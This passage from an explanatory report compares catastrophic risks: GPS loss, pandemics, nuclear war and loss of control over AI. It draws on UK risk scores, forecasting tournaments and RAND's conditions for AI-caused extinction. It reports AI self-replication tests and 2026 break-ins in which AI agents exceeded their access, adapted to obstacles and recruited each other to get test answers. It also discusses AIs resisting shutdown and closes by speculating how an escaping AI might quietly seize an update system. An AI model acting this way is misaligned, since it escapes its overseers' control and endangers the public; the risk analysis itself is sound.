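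The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, thinks the UK government scored the loss of satellite navigation too low. In *PNT loss on UK National Risk Register* (2023), it asks why officials call the effects catastrophic in their introduction but then reach a milder result. The Cabinet Office's earlier *Loss of Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) services* does refer to "catastrophic and cascading effects across the UK and globally". The foundation also asks whether officials chose their assumptions to get a lower score, without offering evidence that they did. Flytkjær and Sabri's estimate of £7.6 billion for a week's outage falls in the "significant" range, so the score is reasonable for an outage of about that length.

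The impact scale stops at "catastrophic", which is a bigger problem for comparisons because a disaster that kills 1,100 people can get the same score as one that kills a million. In the 2023 register, the government's worst-case pandemic would kill up to 840,000 people in the UK. That is at least 840 times the deaths in a "significant" event, which is only one step lower on the chart. The pandemic is also at least five times as likely as the loss of satellite navigation. Multiplying these ratios gives the pandemic an expected death toll at least 4,000 times as high, if deaths from losing satellite navigation stay within the "significant" range.

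Loss of control over AI isn't on the chart. The government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, one that builds up over years, and assesses it separately, although officials do consider how AI could make cyberattacks faster and easier. The 2025 list also has no entry for hacked implants or car fleets, and the nearest entries are cyberattacks on health and social care and on transport. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction.

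### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most detailed forecasts of much larger disasters come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They made forecasts, explained them and tried to change each other's minds. The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

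The table gives the median forecasts for a catastrophe by 2100. The last two columns spread each forecast evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to make it easier to compare with the British scores.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters, per year | Experts, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
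| All causes | 9% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.29% |

The two groups disagreed about the order as well as the size of the risks. Superforecasters were most worried about nuclear weapons, and experts about AI. The gap was even wider for the near future. Experts gave AI a 0.35% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, 35 times the superforecasters' figure. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median estimates for extinction from any cause by 2100 of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The organisers collected the figures for pathogens in a separate survey because they feared open discussion might give someone dangerous ideas.

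Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, report that months of argument hardly narrowed the gap, with "minimal convergence of beliefs". Stubbornness can prevent agreement, but so can a lack of decisive evidence, which seems likely for events that have never happened.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked forecasts on the first questions whose answers were known. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and both had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so that July. The more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about extinction. These results are a reason to distrust the low AI forecasts for 2030, but they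 don't show which group is right about 2100.

None of these forecasts was about pacemakers, cars or GPS. The deadliest pacemaker case calculated earlier, with up to 78,000 deaths, would have to happen about 10,000 times within five years to count as a catastrophe in the tournament. If any forecasters considered infrastructure failures, that risk would be included in their total for all causes. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, all pathogens and natural disasters such as asteroids add up to about 8%, compared with 9% for all causes. But medians from different questions needn't add up to the median for the total, so the difference of one percentage point may not represent risk from other causes.

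The government's estimate of the yearly chance of losing satellite navigation, 0.04–0.2%, is close to the experts' estimate of the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people. Different people made these estimates using different methods, so they do not establish that the two events are equally likely. Still, the similarity is a reason not to assume that an infrastructure disaster must be far more probable just because it is less extreme.

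A later study by the same institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), used a death threshold closer to the worst infrastructure cases. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but a model matched such a team on one test in 2025. With strong safeguards on models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, the experts thought the risk would fall to about 0.4%.

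### Severity without a ranking

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers malfunctions, cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control. It does not rank these risks by expected harm or estimate the probability of a disaster from any of them, but it does describe how the evidence for them differs. For example, criminals and governments already use AI in cyberattacks, whereas the concern about biological weapons rests mostly on tests of what models know and can explain. Bengio's group found that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, and that experts disagreed widely about whether later systems would do so.

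The report's categories can also be confusing, because it lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliable answers and faulty code. A robotaxi that drives into a flood and an AI that resists being shut down both count as malfunctions, though the AI could be much harder to bring back under control. The report came out in February 2026, so it doesn't cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face or the other unauthorised break-ins that summer.

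Declining to rank the risks is defensible, because a ranking would have to compare records of real crimes with guesses about future AI systems. But governments still have to divide their money among these risks, and an unranked list gives them little help.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American think tank, started from human extinction and tried to work out how an AI could cause it through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate heating of the planet. They found extinction extremely hard to bring about, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the world. They could not see how even a large nuclear war would kill everyone, but could not rule out the other two methods.

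According to Vermeer and colleagues, an AI would need four things to create such a threat:

- an objective of causing human extinction
- control of, or integration with, important physical systems
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it or fail to notice
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it are gone

A fleet of hacked cars would provide some of the second item on the list and none of the other three. The list also suggests that extinction would be very unlikely to happen by accident, since the AI would have to keep pursuing it while people tried to stop it. That is a good reason to treat extinction separately from the cases in earlier sections, where a system usually did harm once and people then repaired it. The list is less helpful for a disaster that kills a million people, which might need only one or two of the four items.

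### Four properties that separate the risks

Arguments about which of these risks is most important often depend on what happens after the first hour. Harm that spreads by itself has no obvious upper limit, while a fault in an implant can affect only the patients who have that implant. The arguments also depend on whether anyone can stop the cause, whether people can manage without the damaged system, and whether an adversary will respond to each defence.

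| Event | Does it spread by itself? | Can people halt it? | Can people work around it? | Does an adversary adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty implant update | No | Yes, if the maker notices before sending it to everyone | Hardly, for patients who need constant pacing | No |
| Robotaxi stoppage | No, though traffic jams grow | Usually within hours | Mostly | No |
| Loss of GNSS | No, though other services may then fail | Depends on the cause | Partly, but less as backup clocks drift | Only in an attack |
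| Cyberattack on utilities | Sometimes, through self-copying software | Usually within days or weeks | Often, by running equipment by hand | Yes |
| Pandemic | Yes | Slowly | Partly, by avoiding contact | No, though the pathogen evolves |
| Nuclear war | No, but each side may escalate | Only if the warring governments stop | Hardly | Yes |
| Loss of control over AI | Possibly, by copying itself | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes, if the AI resists |

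Malicious software can spread much like a disease. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm copied itself to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Its spread was curbed when a researcher registered a web address that acted as an off switch. A month later, NotPetya spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Both attacks exploited Windows computers in many industries, whereas a worm written for one maker's cars would have far fewer targets.

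### The case for infrastructure first

One argument for governments to concentrate on infrastructure is that its failures are already happening. Ransomware attacks on hospitals have probably killed patients, robotaxis have delayed ambulances, and airline pilots deal with false GPS signals every day. The case for fixing these problems doesn't depend on forecasts for the year 2100. Many of the remedies, such as better clocks and tested software updates, are also useful whether the next failure comes from a criminal, an AI agent or an engineer's mistake.

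The claim that these failures are more probable is correct for small disasters but weaker for larger ones. A cyberattack or bad update that kills 50 people is surely more likely in the next few years than an event that kills 800 million. But small infrastructure failures are less likely to grow into huge disasters because they mostly can't spread beyond the machines that share the fault, people can often halt them, and many have a manual workaround.

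People can usually work around a failed system, for example by using a paper map when GPS is down, but a patient who depends on a pacemaker has no such fallback. Attackers also adapt, unlike faults. On this view, a compromised update system for life-supporting devices is therefore the strongest candidate for urgent attention, even though implants cause trouble much less often than GPS interference does.

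Neglect is harder to judge. In 2023 the RNT Foundation complained that Britain had had a satellite navigation strategy ready for years, but ministries avoided taking charge of it because the job came with no extra money or staff. That complaint is now partly out of date, because the government announced £155 million for backups and related work in November 2025. The Cabinet Office says about £1 billion supports its new pandemic strategy and another £1.83 billion will pay for a network of biosecurity centres. Under these announcements, biological threats get roughly 18 times as much money as navigation. If the expected deaths differ by a factor of thousands, navigation isn't neglected by comparison. A pound spent on navigation might still do more good, because a backup transmitter is cheap and it is easy to tell whether it works.

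*Washington View*, a column in the satellite navigation magazine *Inside GNSS*, compares local GPS jamming to the frequent street floods that New Orleans residents had learned to live with. The city's worst risk was a rare hurricane that could break its levees, and it had not prepared well enough when Katrina came. The column uses this comparison to argue that America should worry more about a large-scale loss of GPS than about everyday jamming. The argument is good, but anyone who accepts it should also ask whether a pandemic is a worse risk than a large-scale loss of GPS.

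### Threats that spread or direct themselves

The opposing view is that infrastructure failures hardly matter next to a pathogen or an AI that nobody can control, because the harm from those can keep growing. If each infected person infects two others within five days, one case leads to more than a million new infections in the 20th round alone, after 100 days. A harmful update to the pacemakers Abbott recalled in the United States could reach no more than the 465,000 patients who have them.

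Even the superforecasters' lower estimates support this view. A 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen kills at least 800 million people by 2100 equals 6.4 million expected deaths, or about 82,000 a year. A pacemaker update that killed 46,500 people, as in the earlier calculation, would have to happen almost twice a year to cause as many deaths.

This result depends heavily on a forecast that nobody can check. If the superforecasters' figure is 100 times too high, the expected toll falls to about 820 deaths a year, and hospital computer failures might cause a similar number. The institute's 2025 study gives a more reliable comparison because its threshold is less extreme. A 1.5% yearly chance of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 1,500 expected deaths a year. The pacemaker disaster would have to happen about once every 31 years to equal that, and there is no evidence that it is nearly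 that likely.

There is also some evidence that AI removes obstacles to creating biological threats. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which people without expertise wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used advanced AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. Carrying out such a plan would still take much more than writing it, as it would for a plan to attack a water plant.

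An AI that directs itself might combine all four bad properties: it could copy itself, resist being halted, interfere with workarounds and adapt to each new defence. In the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests, models try steps needed to copy themselves to other computers. Success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though the institute had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Those tests covered models released up to October 2025, before the wave of unauthorised break-ins in 2026. The agents in those break-ins adapted to obstacles and recruited each other, but they were trying to get answers to tests, and people eventually stopped them.

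The case for putting self-spreading threats first is strong for pathogens, because pandemics have killed millions of people and how they spread is well understood. The case is more speculative for loss of control over AI. The potential harm is at least as great, but estimates of its probability rely on expert judgement and on early warning signs that people interpret very differently. Loss of control still deserves more attention than a robotaxi stoppage, because a mistake might be impossible to reverse.

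Nuclear war doesn't fit this view well, because it could be enormously destructive without AI and without anything that copies itself. People have already built thousands of warheads, each of which can destroy much of a city, and the decision to use them may take minutes.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the premise of both views. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because new methods have to be turned into useful products and organisations then have to rebuild their work around them. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can kill, since customers, insurers and regulators demand evidence that a system is safe.

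Self-driving cars are one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. Companies with poor safety records, such as Cruise, lost public trust or permission to operate, while the more careful Waymo expanded. California's freeway ban on Waymo fits this pattern. For AI agents, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend familiar protections such as fail-safes, monitoring and giving a program only the access it needs. They also want society to become more resilient so it can absorb failures nobody predicted.

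This argument works best for malfunctions. If a fault can't spread, somebody can halt it, and people have a workaround, engineers can learn from each small failure before a big one happens. The argument is weaker when a whole fleet shares a fault that appears once in several years, because there may be no small failures to learn from.

Slow adoption also delays repairs, as it did with older implants and the recalled Jeeps. Attackers can start using a new AI model on the day it comes out, without needing regulatory approval or having to retrain hospital staff. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, for example to find flaws before attackers do. That should help companies that can send a fix quickly more than it helps a small water utility whose controllers still have default passwords.

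The unauthorised break-ins of 2026 are the hardest evidence to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached real companies during tests, in some cases before the public could use them, so slow adoption by hospitals and carmakers offered no protection. But ordinary engineering of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would have helped, since a properly isolated test network might have prevented most of the break-ins. They and people worried about loss of control disagree mainly about whether such a remedy would still work against a more capable AI that was trying to get out.

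How quickly companies adopt AI matters less for pathogens and nuclear weapons. A terrorist group needs only one laboratory, and a government can bring AI into its military without waiting for consumers to trust it. Resilience measures such as vaccines and stored food help in both cases, but the harm could exceed what any preparation can absorb.

### Failures within a war or a wider attack

The British scores cover most risks one at a time, as did the earlier calculations of deaths and costs. That approach may leave out the most dangerous use of infrastructure attacks, which is to make another disaster worse. Attackers erased Viasat's modems about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine. An internet outage that would normally be a nuisance for most people can stop them from calling for help or finding out where to go if it happens at the start of an invasion.

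Separate scores can mislead. Suppose power, mobile networks and satellite navigation each have a one-in-100 chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three happen in the same year is one in a million. But if a hostile government might attack all three together, the chance of losing them all is roughly the chance that it decides to attack, multiplied by the chance that the whole attack works.

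The four properties also change during a war. A utility can usually run its pumps by hand for a few days, but perhaps not if its staff are sheltering from missiles. Engineers can restore a hacked server, but the attacker may break in again the same night. The Cabinet Office's *Deliberate disruption of UK space systems and space-based services* treats attacks on satellites as part of conflict, separately from accidents. The government plans a large exercise in 2027, Operation Albiston Shadow, to test its response to hybrid attacks, which mix methods such as hacking, sabotage and disinformation.

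Most deaths in such a war would still come from the fighting. Failures of GPS and other infrastructure would account only for the deaths that would not have happened otherwise. There could be many of these if hospitals lost power and ambulances lost contact as casualties arrived. Hacked pacemakers would add few deaths, although killing a particular leader this way could have consequences far beyond one patient.

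An attack on GPS could also make nuclear war more likely. GPS satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, so the United States might interpret an attack on the satellites themselves as an attempt to blind it before a nuclear strike. Ordinary jamming on the ground wouldn't affect those sensors. This danger depends on what a government believes in a crisis and has almost nothing to do with the traffic jams and late deliveries in the economic studies.

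An AI trying to escape human control might likewise attack communications or computer networks to slow the response. This fits RAND's requirement that an extinction-level AI should be able to influence physical systems. But such an AI would have to be selective, because it would itself depend on electricity, data centres and working networks. Cutting a whole country's power could shut down the computers it was running on. It would have more reason to take over an update system quietly and keep it working, which would be harder to notice than a blackout.
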